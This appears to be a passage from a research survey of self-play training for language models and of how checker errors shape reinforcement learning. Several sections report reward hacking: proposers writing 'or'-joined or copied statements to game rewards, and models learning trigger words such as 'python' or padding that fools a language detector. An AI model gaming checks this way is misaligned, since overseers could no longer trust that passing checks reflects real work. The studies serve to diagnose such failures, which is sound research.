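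The longer question may also seem harder. It gives the solver more to misread, and a few wrong answers would raise the question's reward from 0 towards 1. To measure difficulty, Yu, Liang and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro answer the questions and counted how often Qwen3-8B-Base gave a different answer. This measure also rose during training, which they attribute mainly to longer questions rather than deeper reasoning.

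The early fall in diversity is good evidence of narrowing, because it happened before the questions became much longer. The cause of the later rise in difficulty is less certain. Nobody shortened the long questions to test whether the solver would then get them right. Questions with no settled answer would also count as difficult, since Gemini and Qwen could interpret them differently.

### Absolute Zero and tasks that a program can run

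Code offers a way to avoid wrong labels. In *Absolute Zero* (2025), one model writes and solves three kinds of task about short programs: predicting the output, finding an input that produces a given output, and writing a program that fits examples.

Suppose a program removes duplicates from a list and sorts it, and the input is [3, 1, 3]. If six of eight attempts predict [1, 3, 3] and two predict [1, 3], a majority vote would make [1, 3, 3] the label. But running the program in Python returns [1, 3], so the two correct attempts get the reward instead.

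The proposer gets the usual reward for code tasks, one minus the solver's success rate, so a task solved in one of eight attempts earns 0.875 and a task solved in four of eight earns 0.5. This favors the hardest tasks the solver can still solve, whereas R-Zero favors tasks on which the solver's answers are evenly split.

Running code provides correct labels, but only in a narrow domain. The model can practice writing many different programs, but never giving advice or writing a story, because code can't grade either. This restriction is a design choice, so it isn't evidence that proposers drift toward checkable tasks during training.

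Absolute Zero's correct labels didn't make it consistently better than R-Zero. In Huang, Yu and colleagues' comparison, R-Zero had the higher mathematics average with all four models tested, unsurprisingly, since it trains on mathematics. On general reasoning tests, R-Zero led by 1.8 points with Qwen3-4B-Base and 0.1 with Qwen3-8B-Base, but Absolute Zero led by 4.9 with the Llama-derived OctoThinker-3B.

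Within a narrow domain, a reward can also depend on the task itself. Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play*, trained a model on optimization problems such as scheduling and used an established optimization program to check the answers. Their proposer receives a higher reward for problems whose constraints share variables and interact, and a lower one for duplicated parts. This reward worked better than one based on the solver's success rate. Essays have no equally clear structure for a program to measure.

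### A third role that scores relevance

Even when a program checks every answer, the proposer can learn to write useless tasks. Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, using 3,323 mathematical statements in Lean, a language in which a program can check proofs. The proposer sees a target statement that the solver hasn't proved yet and writes a simpler, related one. The solver attempts both.

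A third copy of the model, the guide, scores how relevant the new statement is to the target and how clearly it is written. The proposer's reward is

(1 − success rate) × guide score

before rescaling within the batch. It is zero if the solver never succeeds or if the statement is among the easiest 30% in the batch. For example, suppose two statements are each proved in two of eight attempts. With guide scores of 0.9 and 0.2, they earn 0.68 and 0.15. Under a reward based on difficulty alone, both would earn 0.75.

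Without the guide, the proposer eventually wrote long statements made of parts joined by "or". More than 80% of its conclusions had this form, compared with less than 10% in the target set, and the average conclusion was nearly ten times as long. The solver can prove an "or" statement by proving any one part, so a statement can look complicated and still be solvable. The proposer produced more solvable problems this way, but the solver proved fewer of the targets.

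With the guide, the generated tasks stayed close to the target set in length and form, partly because the guide's instructions favor simple conclusions. The number of targets proved is a better test, and the guide helped less by that measure. A curve fitted to each run predicts that the solver would eventually prove 67.1% of the targets with the guide and 65.5% without it. The researchers treat differences below 1.1 points with caution, so this 1.6-point gap is only slightly larger than the uncertainty in the fit.

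Showing the proposer an unsolved target seems to matter more. When the proposer saw no target and had no guide, the method did no better than training on the targets alone. The full method's predicted final share of solved targets was 7% higher than that of training on the targets alone. After long training, the 7B model proved more targets than a 671B version did with four attempts at each.

*Test-Time Self-Play* (Yoshiyama, Ashirmatov and colleagues, 2026) deliberately narrows the tasks even further. Its proposer uses R-Zero's reward shape but writes practice problems for a single programming problem, with Python supplying the answers. This raised the share of correct solutions by 35 points when no check was available for the target problem. It didn't help when the original model almost never solved the target. Narrowing can therefore be useful if a developer chooses the direction.

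The guide needs that kind of direction too. During a long trial run, Bailey and colleagues read the generated problems, noted the flaws, and revised the guide's instructions to penalize those flaws. Human judgment therefore entered through the instructions rather than through labels on individual tasks. The guide is also a judge, so a proposer could learn to exploit it, though the runs with Lean showed no obvious sign of this.

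### CompassPlay and the effect of a task on training

A solver can learn different things from two equally difficult tasks. *CompassPlay* rewards a task if training on it would change the solver in the same direction as training on chosen reference problems.

To measure this, a program calculates how each of the solver's parameters would change to make a verified solution to the new task more likely. This list of changes is the task's gradient. The program does the same for the reference solutions, and the reward is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients:

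reward = (task gradient · reference gradient) ÷ (length of task gradient × length of reference gradient)

Suppose a model has only two parameters and the reference gradient is (1, 0). A task with gradient (3, 4) scores 3 ÷ 5 = 0.6, and one with gradient (0, 5) scores 0, even if the solver succeeds on half its attempts at both. Dividing by the gradients' lengths prevents a task from scoring higher just because its gradient is larger.

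In the coding experiments, the reference set was 32 mathematics problems that the proposer never saw. The proposer still generated tasks about programs, as in Absolute Zero, and the comparison run used Absolute Zero's difficulty reward. Results for both runs are averages over three repeats.

| Proposer's reward | Coding | Mathematics | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (only the solver's objective) | 55.0 | 48.0 | 70 |
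| Difficulty | 56.9 | 47.7 | 71 |
| Match with reference problems | 58.4 | 50.4 | 95 |

The 2.7-point gain in mathematics over the difficulty reward is about as large as the variation between repeats. The new reward also took a third more computing time. When both methods had used 69 GPU-hours, the gap was 0.7 points in mathematics and 1.0 in coding. The new reward may help, but the evidence from these runs is modest.

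In the Lean experiments, the proposer could take a shortcut by copying a theorem it could see. The reference was the solver's own proof of that theorem, and a copy of the theorem has nearly the same gradient. By iteration 75, 96% of the eligible statements were near-copies. With the difficulty reward, copies fell below 1% by iteration 40.

Multiplying the reward by one minus the word overlap with the original theorem kept copying below 0.5% from iteration 60 on. With this change, the solver proved as many theorems as it had by the end of training with the difficulty reward, using 40% fewer GPU-hours. After equal numbers of iterations, it had proved 2,031 theorems with the change and 2,010 with the difficulty reward, in one run each. A reward for novelty alone also eliminated copying, but the solver proved fewer theorems than with the difficulty reward, so more varied tasks aren't necessarily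 more useful.

CompassPlay needs reference solutions and a verified solution to each new task. A developer could use good human essays as references, but would still need a way to verify an essay written for a new prompt.

### Evidence from open-ended tasks

There is fairly strong evidence that self-generated tasks lose variety in mathematics. R-Zero's word-pair diversity fell by almost half, and the Lean proposers filled their output with "or" statements in one experiment and copies in another. These are different kinds of narrowing, and each depended on the reward, so the exact amounts won't apply to other systems.

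For open-ended tasks, the best measurement was taken on models before any self-play. Yu, Mou and colleagues had several models write 1,000 requests each without examples, then estimated the effective number of distinct kinds of request in each set. The most varied set, from DeepSeek-V4, scored 12.0, while a collection of only 175 existing instructions scored 20.0. A proposer may therefore start with a narrow range of tasks. The measurement doesn't show whether training narrows that range further, and Yu, Mou and colleagues treat the loss of diversity in such loops as an open question.

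*Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* (Kuba, Gu and colleagues, 2025) applies a proposer-solver loop to general instructions. A reward model scored the solver's responses, and the proposer earned more when those scores were low. Some runs degenerated into what the researchers call "adversarial nonsense". With one reward model, the solver learned to answer most requests in Python, whether or not code was useful. Training continued without this breakdown when the researchers added the original model's rating of the request and response to both roles' rewards.

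The paper includes three of the proposer's prompts. One from iteration 500 asks how Montessori classrooms differ from traditional ones, and one from iteration 1,500 asks for a new programming language in under 1,000 characters. Three prompts are far too few to establish a trend toward technical tasks.

This proposer's reward also lacks R-Zero's bias, because it doesn't depend on matching answers. The proposer gets the same reward for an essay prompt as for a mathematics problem if both lead to equally low scores. It might instead drift toward tasks on which the reward model gives unfairly low scores. *J-Zero* uses a similar reward, and *G-Zero* (2026) also applies self-play to open-ended generation, so not every self-play loop is biased toward checkable tasks.

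None of these experiments measured a shift from open-ended to easily checked tasks during training. R-Zero asked its proposer only for mathematics, and the code and Lean systems also fixed the domain in advance. The argument for such a shift is based on the arithmetic of R-Zero's reward and filter, which is convincing for that design but provides little evidence about loops that use a judge. Yu, Mou and colleagues found that most self-play studies concern checkable domains, but that reflects what researchers chose to study.

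Filtering out bad tasks can introduce the same bias. In *Skill Self-Play*, the proposer supplies a reference answer, and a task counts as valid only if the solver's most common answer matches it. This removes many ill-posed questions, but it would also exclude essay tasks and hard questions that most of the solver's attempts get wrong.

In a direct test, researchers would let a proposer choose freely among mathematics, advice and essays, and track the share of each during training. They would need to count tasks before and after the filter. If half of R-Zero's 8,000 candidates were essay prompts, the filter would remove all 4,000 even if the proposer hadn't changed. They would also need a control run with the rewards shuffled among the proposer's tasks, since the mix could drift by chance.

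## SPICE and R-Few, self-play anchored in documents or human examples

R-Zero's questions and labels both came from the model being trained, and the labels became less accurate as the questions got harder. Two later methods give the proposer outside material. *SPICE* (Liu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) uses documents. Yu, Liang and colleagues, who measured R-Zero's loss of variety, add a small pool of human examples in R-Few.

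### Questions from a hidden passage

In SPICE, one model acts as both proposer and solver. As the proposer, it reads a passage of up to 5,992 tokens and writes a question, along with an answer taken from the passage. The question either has four options or asks for a number, an expression or a few words. As the solver, the model answers the question eight times without seeing the passage. A program compares each answer with the proposer's, and a match earns a reward of 1.

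Liu and colleagues call this difference in the two roles' access to information *information asymmetry*. R-Zero's proposer has no information that its solver lacks. In SPICE, the proposer can write questions about material the model hasn't learned, and the label comes from the passage instead of a majority vote.

The solver can't learn a new fact directly, because it never reads the passage. Training can only strengthen answers the solver already gives some of the time.

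The proposer's reward depends on how much the solver's scores vary. If p is the share of correct answers, the variance is p(1 − p), which reaches its maximum of 0.25 when half the answers are right:

reward = exp(−(p(1 − p) − 0.25)² ÷ 0.02)

With eight answers, the reward is 1 for four correct, 0.99 for three or five, 0.82 for two or six, 0.37 for one or seven, and 0.04 for none or all. A question in the wrong format gets −0.1.

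Two of the published questions come from the same passage about the solar system, which gives the diameters of the Sun (1,391,000 km) and the Moon (3,475 km) and the distance from the Earth to the Sun (149,600,000 km). It also explains that the Moon must look as large as the Sun for a solar eclipse to occur. At step 50, the proposer's question was what the Moon's diameter is. At step 480, its question was how far an alien planet is from a star the size of the Sun, given that the planet's moon is 3,475 km across, orbits at 374,000 km and exactly covers the star.

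The solver has to set two ratios equal:

3,475 ÷ 374,000 = 1,391,000 ÷ distance

The distance comes to about 149.7 million km, and the nearest option is 149.6 million. Early in training, the solver guessed that stars are about 1,000 times farther away than moons and chose 374 million, but later it worked through the ratios. The second question is harder than the first, but the alien system is a copy of our own, so a solver that remembers the Earth-Sun distance could pick the right option without any geometry.

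### Gains with and without documents

Liu and colleagues trained four base models for 640 iterations on 20,000 documents, half on mathematics and half on general subjects. The table shows average scores on eleven mathematics and general reasoning benchmarks. In the fixed-proposer runs, the larger Qwen3-32B-Instruct wrote questions from the documents, and only the solver was trained.

| Model | No training | R-Zero | Absolute Zero | Fixed proposer | SPICE |
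|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 35.8 | 39.5 | 40.7 | 43.0 | 44.9 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 43.0 | 46.3 | 46.5 | 45.6 | 48.7 |
| OctoThinker-3B | 14.7 | 20.3 | 21.7 | 21.0 | 25.2 |
| OctoThinker-8B | 20.5 | 29.9 | 29.4 | 28.2 | 32.4 |

SPICE had the highest average with every model. It beat the fixed proposer by 1.9 to 4.2 points, which suggests a proposer that adapts to the solver is more useful than a larger, fixed one.

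Self-play without documents raised Qwen3-4B-Base's score from 35.8 to 40.7, compared with 43.9 with documents, so it produced about 60% of the gain. The main table gives 44.9 for the full method, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.

The choice of documents affected what the model learned. With only mathematical documents, it averaged 53.4 in mathematics and 29.8 in general reasoning. With only general documents, it averaged 44.4 and 37.0.

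Some scores in the published tables match unexpectedly. In 19 of the 44 combinations of model and benchmark, SPICE's score equals the best score in any other column to the decimal place. Such ties are unsurprising on a small test but should be rare on AIME, where each score averages 32 runs. In a comparison of proposer rewards, the scores for Absolute Zero's reward match those of the full Absolute Zero system on all eleven benchmarks, so the comparison doesn't seem to isolate the effect of the reward.

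Tests by other teams found smaller benefits. *WIST* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) rebuilt SPICE from its description and trained it for 50 steps on mathematical documents. This version beat R-Zero by 1.2 points with Qwen3-4B-Base and 0.5 with the 8B model, compared with 5.4 and 2.4 in the SPICE paper. The shorter training and narrower documents may explain part of the difference.

*CasePlay* (2026) tested SPICE on medicine, using case reports, doctors' accounts of individual patients. SPICE raised an 8B model's average on seven benchmarks from 63.1 to 63.7, while R-Zero lowered it to 62.4. With a 4B model, SPICE added 2.8 points. Before any self-play, fine-tuning on about 10,000 examples made with help from a stronger model had already raised the 8B model from 41.0 to 63.1. As with J-Zero, some of the large gains that the other papers report from raw base models may come from learning the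 expected form of answer.

### Documents from the open web

SPICE requires a suitable collection of documents, but WIST needs only the name of a subject. The model divides the subject into ever narrower topics, for example from mathematics to calculus to differential equations to the method of undetermined coefficients. To catch invented topics, a program rejects any new topic above the final level unless its name closely matches a Wikipedia title. The program then searches the web for the narrowest topic and cleans the pages it finds. Self-play on those pages works as in SPICE.

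WIST returns more often to topics that have recently produced questions of medium difficulty, which the solver answered correctly in three to five of eight attempts. Over 50 steps, it used about 15,000 pages. Qwen3-4B-Base scored 43.1 with this method, 41.9 when WIST chose topics at random, and 41.8 with the rebuilt SPICE.

Web pages are noisier than a curated collection. When Li and colleagues extracted the text of each page but skipped the checks for source, relevance and duplication, the score fell to 42.0. With the 3B model, even the full version of WIST did slightly worse than SPICE (24.5 against 25.2). The researchers suggest that noise harms small models more.

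The method also worked for medicine, at least with larger models. Qwen3-8B-Base rose from 40.2 to 55.0 on three medical tests, while SPICE using a collection of medical papers reached 53.1 and R-Zero reached 45.1. With the 4B model, no method gained as much as two points. These figures come from each run's best checkpoint, so they are probably a little high.

### Bad questions, wrong answers and false sources

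SPICE instructs the proposer to write questions that the solver can answer without the passage. But the program checks only the format, and the variance reward can favor questions that break this rule.

Suppose a case report mentions that the patient lives in Leeds, and the proposer asks which of four cities the patient lives in. The solver can only guess. If it picks each option equally often, it gets two answers in eight right on average, and the proposer's average reward is 0.68. If the solver were guessing, a question with the wrong option marked as correct would get the same average reward. Hiding the passage from the solver makes it easy to write questions that can only be guessed, because most passages contain details that nobody could work out without reading the passage.

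*Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025) argues more generally that a capable enough proposer can keep the solver at the ideal success rate without teaching it anything useful. It suggests strong grounding and limited self-play as remedies. The Leeds question comes from a real document, so grounding questions in documents isn't enough.

Letting the solver search for evidence is one way to reduce guessing. *SCOPE* does this, and its filter rejects tasks about people or things that the solver couldn't identify by searching. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes a related method, Search Self-play, which produces its training targets from material found during a search.

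*CasePlay* provides the best evidence on question quality. It collected SPICE questions that the solver answered correctly half the time, the rate that earns the full reward. It then used DeepSeek-V3.2 to grade 5,000 of them from 0 to 1 on the use of several clues, the depth of reasoning and the quality of the options, and 31.3% scored 0.6 or lower. Training on a random set of the questions raised the model's average from 63.1 to 63.5, while training on a matched set with scores above 0.6 raised it to 64.3.

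SPICE's proposer also kept returning to the same parts of each report, and its questions eventually covered only 33% of the clinical details. CasePlay lists up to four key points per report and has the proposer write questions about each in turn. It also adds ratings of question quality to the proposer's reward. Coverage rose to 42%, and the trained model averaged 66.2, or 64.3 without the quality ratings. The solver gives these ratings, so the gain from them relies on a judge inside the loop, though they correlated fairly well (0.705) with DeepSeek-V3.2's ratings.

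Wrong answer keys are harder to detect than shallow questions. As SPICE's proposer trained, an earlier version of the solver became less accurate on the proposer's questions, dropping from 55% to 35%. Harder questions could explain the drop, but so could more mistakes in the answer keys, and Liu and colleagues don't report how often the keys are right.

In *DARC*, Fan, Ye and Lin (2026) have a copy of the solver that can read the document answer each question several times, rather than relying on a single extraction. Its most common answer becomes the label if enough of the answers agree. A judge also checks that the question comes from the document, and the proposer gets a reward of −1 if it doesn't. In CasePlay's medical tests, DARC beat SPICE by 1.3 points with the 8B model and 0.9 with the 4B model, but trailed it by 0.4 with a 3B model.

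A vote among readers doesn't help if the document is wrong. If a web page gives the Moon's diameter as 4,375 km, every careful reader will give that answer. A solver that always gives the correct answer, 3,475 km, would get the same score on all eight attempts and learn nothing from the question. But if a few of its answers happened to match the page, training would make the mistake more likely.

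### Human examples in R-Few

R-Few changes R-Zero in two main ways. First, the proposer receives up to five randomly chosen human questions as examples before writing its own. Sometimes it receives none, as in R-Zero. Second, the solver trains on a mixture of generated and human questions, limited to those it gets right 30% to 70% of the time. The answers to generated questions still come from majority votes, but the human questions come with answers and are given extra weight.

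The text of the R-Few paper describes a term in the proposer's reward for similarity to the human examples, but the paper's formula and algorithm both omit it. Anyone repeating the experiment would have to guess whether to use it.

The examples came from WebInstruct, a set of 232,000 question-answer pairs collected from the web. Yu, Liang and colleagues used either 1% of it (about 2,300 examples) or 5% (about 11,600). They describe the examples as human-labeled, although Fan and colleagues note that datasets of this kind often rely on stronger models for quality control. General-Reasoner, the supervised comparison, was trained on the full set. Scores are averages over nine benchmarks.

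| Method | Human examples | Qwen3-4B-Base | Qwen3-8B-Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0 | 41.9 | 49.9 |
| R-Zero | 0 | 48.2 | 53.7 |
| SPICE | 0 | 51.4 | 55.4 |
| R-Few (1%) | 2,300 | 49.9 | 55.1 |
| R-Few (5%) | 11,600 | 50.7 | 56.7 |
| General-Reasoner | 232,000 | 54.3 | 56.0 |

Both versions of R-Few beat R-Zero at both model sizes. SPICE beats R-Few with the 4B model, but R-Few (5%) beats SPICE with the 8B model.

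The human examples also seem to have prevented the narrowing seen in R-Zero. R-Few's questions stayed stable in length and in their variety of word pairs.

Examples also influence which subjects a model improves in. When Yu, Liang and colleagues drew the examples from a single field, the model usually improved most on test questions from that field. In a separate experiment without training, Yu, Mou and colleagues found that examples shifted a proposer's requests towards the subjects of the examples but usually also broadened the range of requests. The best method of using 175 existing instructions as examples produced effectively 29.1 kinds of request, compared with 20.0 in the instructions themselves. Methods that expanded on a few examples at a time stayed closer to 20.0. The researchers warn that a self-play loop may amplify any bias in its starting examples.

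### Whether 1% to 5% is enough

The 8B results suggest that a developer could use 11,600 examples instead of 232,000 and get about the same scores. R-Few (5%) beat General-Reasoner by 0.7 points overall, but that lead depends on one contest benchmark, AMC, where R-Few scored 72.3 and General-Reasoner 64.8. Without AMC, General-Reasoner leads by 54.9 to 54.8. With the 4B model, however, R-Few was 3.6 points behind.

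It is also unclear how much self-play contributed, because the published tables include no run trained only on the 2,300 or 11,600 human examples. Ordinary training on those examples might account for much of the gain over R-Zero. R-Few's solver trained for 100 steps with a batch size of 512. If the batch size counts questions, the whole run used 51,200 questions, including repeats. The 11,600 human examples could therefore make up a large share of the training data, even though they are only 5% of WebInstruct.

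The closest test to using the human examples alone left the proposer untrained. The mathematics average fell by 1.9 points according to the paper's text and 3.0 according to its table, so training the proposer seems to help. But the untrained proposer still wrote questions, so the test doesn't show what the human examples could do by themselves.

The comparison with SPICE is weaker still, because Yu, Liang and colleagues copied SPICE's scores from the original paper. (SPICE's 4B average is 51.4 in their table and 44.9 in the original because they left out the two AIME contests, where scores are low.) Both teams ran R-Zero themselves with the 4B model, and it averaged 46.6 on the nine shared benchmarks in one team's tests and 48.2 in the other's. That 1.6-point difference is larger than SPICE's 0.7-point lead at 4B and R-Few's 1.3-point lead at 8B, so we can't tell from the table which method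 is better.

The results show only that adding 2,300 to 11,600 examples improved R-Zero by 1.4 to 3.0 points on questions with short answers. The number of examples needed for essays or advice could be very different, because majority votes can't label generated tasks of those kinds. Yu, Liang and colleagues leave such tasks to future work.

### The cost of documents and examples

SPICE needs no labels, and its documents came from free collections, so the main expense is computing. Each iteration uses 128 documents, with up to eight questions per document and eight answers per question. That makes up to 5.2 million answers over 640 iterations. Liu and colleagues used eight H200 processors for each experiment. A program checks the answers, which adds little to the expense. R-Few would need about two million answers if its batches count prompts.

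WIST also has to search for pages and clean them, but the solver's answers need no searches of their own.

Human examples take little work to obtain if a dataset already exists. In a new field, at ten minutes for each question and answer, writing 2,300 examples would take about 380 hours, and writing 11,600 would take about 1,930. Many specialist fields already have plenty of documents, so a developer there could start with those and use some of the saved time to check a sample of the extracted answers.

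## How many checking errors a training loop can tolerate

R-Zero's 4B model kept improving when, by one count, about half of its labels were wrong, while other models have collapsed when trained with checkers that made few mistakes at first. The harm from errors depends largely on which responses they reward, and this is easiest to see when the tasks stay fixed.

### The reward gap between good and bad responses

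Suppose a checker gives a reward of 1 to every response it accepts and 0 to the rest. If it accepts 90% of good responses, a good response has an expected reward of 0.9. If it also accepts 30% of bad ones, a bad response has an expected reward of 0.3. The gap between them is the Youden index, J:

J = share of good responses accepted − share of bad responses accepted = 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6

Now suppose the model writes 100 responses and only 20 are good.

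| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Bad | 24 | 56 | 80 |
| Total | 42 | 58 | 100 |

Of the 42 rewarded responses, 18 (43%) are good, compared with 20% of the whole batch, so the reward still favors good responses. If GRPO treats the 100 responses as one group, the mean reward is 0.42 and the standard deviation is 0.49. Good responses then get an average advantage of +0.97 and bad ones −0.24. The gap of 1.22 equals J divided by the standard deviation. A perfect checker would produce a gap of 2.5, so the errors cut the gap by about half but don't reverse it.

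Accuracy and precision can mislead. A checker that rejects everything judges 80 of these 100 responses correctly, compared with 74 for the checker in the table, but its J is 0 and the model learns nothing from it. If 80 of 100 responses are good and a checker accepts half of the good ones and half of the bad ones, 80% of the responses it rewards are good, but its J is also 0.

### Learning above, at and below zero

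Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out where training leads if this gap persists. In the simplest case, with p as the model's probability of giving a bad response,

rate of change of p = −η × (J ÷ σ) × p²(1 − p)²

where η is the step size and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Everything except J is positive, so the sign of J sets the direction. If J is above zero, bad responses die out. At zero, as with coin-flip rewards, there is no systematic change. Below zero, bad responses take over. Errors that leave J above zero only slow learning down, which the researchers describe as affecting its "rate, not fate".

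This result assumes that the chance of a checking error depends only on whether the response is good, that updates are small and use fresh responses, and that the model already produces some good responses. It also assumes no penalty for drifting from the original model. With such a penalty, the model settles at an accuracy that depends on J, so a noisier checker leaves it permanently less accurate.

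Rad and colleagues tested the prediction by training Qwen2.5-3B on Python problems and flipping the verdicts at random. The model started at 12.8% accuracy. Each result is an average of five runs.

| J | Bad responses accepted | Good responses rejected | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
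| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

The direction changes at zero, as predicted. Training stopped after 1,410 steps, when the noisy runs were still behind, so the experiment doesn't show that they would eventually catch up. A developer with a fixed budget would end up with a worse model if it learned more slowly.

The two runs with a J of 0.3 also ended at different accuracies, which the standard deviation can explain. At the starting accuracy, J ÷ σ is 1.56 if all the errors are false negatives and 0.68 if they are all false positives. Rad and colleagues instead connect the difference to their result for late training, but that result favors checkers with no false negatives, the opposite of what they observed.

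### Random flips and model checkers

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3-8B on 374 short Python problems with three tests each. With probability p, they inverted every test result for a whole group of responses. This reverses the sign of each advantage, so if A is the correct advantage, the average is

(1 − p) × A − p × A = (1 − 2p) × A

At 20% noise, the average is 0.6A, and J is 0.6, as in the worked example.

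Without noise, the model's average score at two late checkpoints was 0.890, where 1 means passing every test. Noise of up to 20% lowered the score by less than 0.01 on average, and 30% lowered it by about 0.02. But the 95% interval at 20% noise runs from a loss of 0.029 to a gain of 0.018, so the true loss could be larger. Scores dropped substantially at 40%. Responses without a code block were still penalized as usual when the test results were inverted, so some of the improvement may come from learning the format.

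Flipping individual responses did more damage than flipping whole groups. At 10% noise, where J is 0.8 for both kinds of flip, the best score was 0.864 with individual flips and 0.891 with group flips, compared with 0.900 without noise. A group flip either preserves the order of the responses or reverses it, while individual flips scramble it. The score for individual flips comes from only two runs, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

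Tolerance also varies between models. *Checking the Checkers* cites an experiment in which Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on MATH-500 with the rewards inverted for 40% of questions, compared with 75.9% without noise. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when the rewards were inverted for 30% of questions, although J is still 0.4 at that rate.

Plesner and colleagues then replaced the tests with a model that read each program and predicted which tests it would pass. With a 30B checker, the best score was 0.871. With a 4B checker, it was 0.704, and the score later fell to 0.652 while the reward from the checker kept rising. Both checkers accepted more than 90% of good responses, so the weaker one probably did harm by accepting bad ones. The study had only one run per checker, and each checker graded a different model's responses, so the comparison can't isolate the cause.

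### Errors that a model can learn to trigger

A bad response that earns a reward through random error will probably not earn it next time, but the model can learn to trigger systematic errors because they depend on the response itself.

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, compared the two kinds of error by planting them in a checker for decimal sums. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B, which both started near 20% accuracy and reached about 90% with a correct checker. Moderate random errors delayed learning but had little effect on the final result.

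When the checker accepted any answer that contained a chosen word, final accuracy depended heavily on the word. *Checking the Checkers* reports 85.6% with a correct checker, 64.3% when the word was "Certainly", and 0.6% when it was "python". The model added "Certainly" to the start of otherwise normal solutions, but "python" led it to write code and invent the output, much as Qwen2.5-Math-7B does, and the invented answers were wrong.

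J never fell below zero in these runs because the checker still accepted every correct answer. If the word is rare at first, J starts close to 1. The prediction that bad responses will disappear fails here because it depends on all bad responses being equally likely to be accepted. Wrong answers containing the word received the same reward as correct ones, and using the word was easier to learn than arithmetic. Once every response contains the word, all rewards are equal, J is zero, and the rewards can't move the model back towards correct answers. An estimate of J from human labels collected before training would not reveal this problem.

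Egashira and colleagues found two better predictors, which are how often the trigger appears before training and its *conditional advantage*, the average advantage that responses with the trigger would get from a correct checker. Common triggers led to collapse if their conditional advantage was negative and usually to a plateau if it was positive. Rare triggers with a negative conditional advantage gradually disappeared because correct answers earned rewards more often.

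The checker's initial number of errors poorly predicted how good the trained model would be. When the checker accepted any answer within a set distance of the right one, accuracy leveled off early. When it accepted near misses on only one side, either too high or too low, it made fewer errors at first but produced a worse model. The researchers suggest that a one-sided error teaches the model to overestimate or underestimate.

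False negatives were much less harmful. One checker rejected every answer in English, which at first meant almost every correct answer. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to insert repetitive English words that made the language detector misclassify its answers. Both then got better at the sums. But a model can't work around a checker that rejects all answers in a subject, so it learns nothing about that subject.

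When a correct checker was used for one step in ten, runs that had plateaued were only delayed. Preventing the collapse required a correct checker on every second step. In most cases the model kept using the trigger but learned to combine it with correct reasoning.

### Leaky tests in real use

Some systematic errors do little harm. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, studied a real set of Python problems whose tests, about three per problem, let some wrong programs through. These errors are systematic because the same wrong program passes every time. Zhang trained a 1.5B model for 400 steps per run, with five runs using these tests and five using about 105 automatically generated tests per problem.

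The weak tests raised the training reward by 8.37 points. On held-out problems, graded with the larger test sets, the model trained on weak tests was only 0.20 points behind, and the upper bound on that gap was 0.75. Zhang had fixed this comparison and its margin before collecting the data, which makes the result more convincing. But neither version improved by more than 2.9 points on either held-out benchmark, so the bound still allows a loss of about a third of the gain.

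The weak tests probably did little harm because there was no shared trick to learn. A particular bug usually passes only one problem's tests, whereas a word like "python" works on every task. The untrained model already made the same kinds of mistakes, and on the problem with the most verified wrong programs, all 55 were different. False rewards also didn't become more common over 800 steps in two other small models. A stronger model might still find a weakness that many of the tests share.

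The larger test sets had faults too. Zhang examined all 2,821 programs that earned a reward from the weak tests but failed the larger ones, and confirmed that 47.57% were wrong.

Developers can find many of these leaks before training. Zhang sampled 16 programs per problem from the untrained model and counted how many passed the weak tests but failed the stronger ones. These counts predicted which problems would later give false rewards, with a rank correlation of 0.80. Repairing the tests for the 18 worst problems would remove about half of the false rewards.

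### Labels that are always wrong

Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, argue that bad data partly explains why training has seemed to tolerate wrong labels. They rechecked the wrong-answer labels from *Spurious Rewards* and found that 16.4% were either correct or flagged as possibly correct by their screening. They removed these and trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the remaining wrong labels. The model scored 9.0 points lower on MATH-500 than it did with correct labels, and about the same as it did with a format-only reward.

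They also mixed correct and wrong labels. The average drop in benchmark scores grew from 1.5 points with 10% wrong labels to 9.8 points with 100%, and they found no safe level. With 50% wrong labels, none of five modified training algorithms, including one designed for noisy rewards, consistently beat ordinary GRPO.

These labels are especially harmful because they are the model's own wrong answers, which it is likely to repeat. Suppose 30% of the wrong answers to a question match its wrong label. The checker rejects every correct answer and accepts 30% of the wrong ones, so J for that question is −0.3. If one question in ten is like this and the checker is perfect on the rest, the average J is 0.87, but training still pushes the model towards a wrong answer on those questions every time they come up.

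Human labeling errors can do similar damage. Zhu and Kang checked 600 examples from a dataset for translating questions into database queries and corrected 372 of them. Across five models, training on the corrected examples gave accuracy 5.7 to 12.1 points higher than training on the originals.

*Checking the Checkers* attributes the difference between these results and those of Plesner and colleagues to the type of error. Plesner and colleagues drew new random flips each time a problem came up, so over repeated passes a problem usually received the correct verdict more often than the wrong one, whereas a wrong label stays wrong on every pass. The two teams' results are also closer at low error rates than their conclusions suggest, since a loss of 1.5 points is within the interval Plesner and colleagues report for 20% noise.

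### Models that miss their own errors

Using the model as its own checker would save a developer from writing tests or labels. Xu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards*, had two Qwen3 models check their own solutions to olympiad mathematics problems for errors. The 4B model flagged 12.5% of its wrong answers and the 8B model flagged 8.8%. At least 95.8% of the answers each model flagged were wrong.

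The reliable rejections are misleading because these checkers accepted nearly everything, and about 45% of what they accepted was wrong. The published figures imply a J of about 0.12 for the 4B model and 0.09 for the 8B model. For code, running a few public tests flagged 82% to 91% of wrong programs and by definition rejected no correct ones, so J was 0.82 to 0.91.

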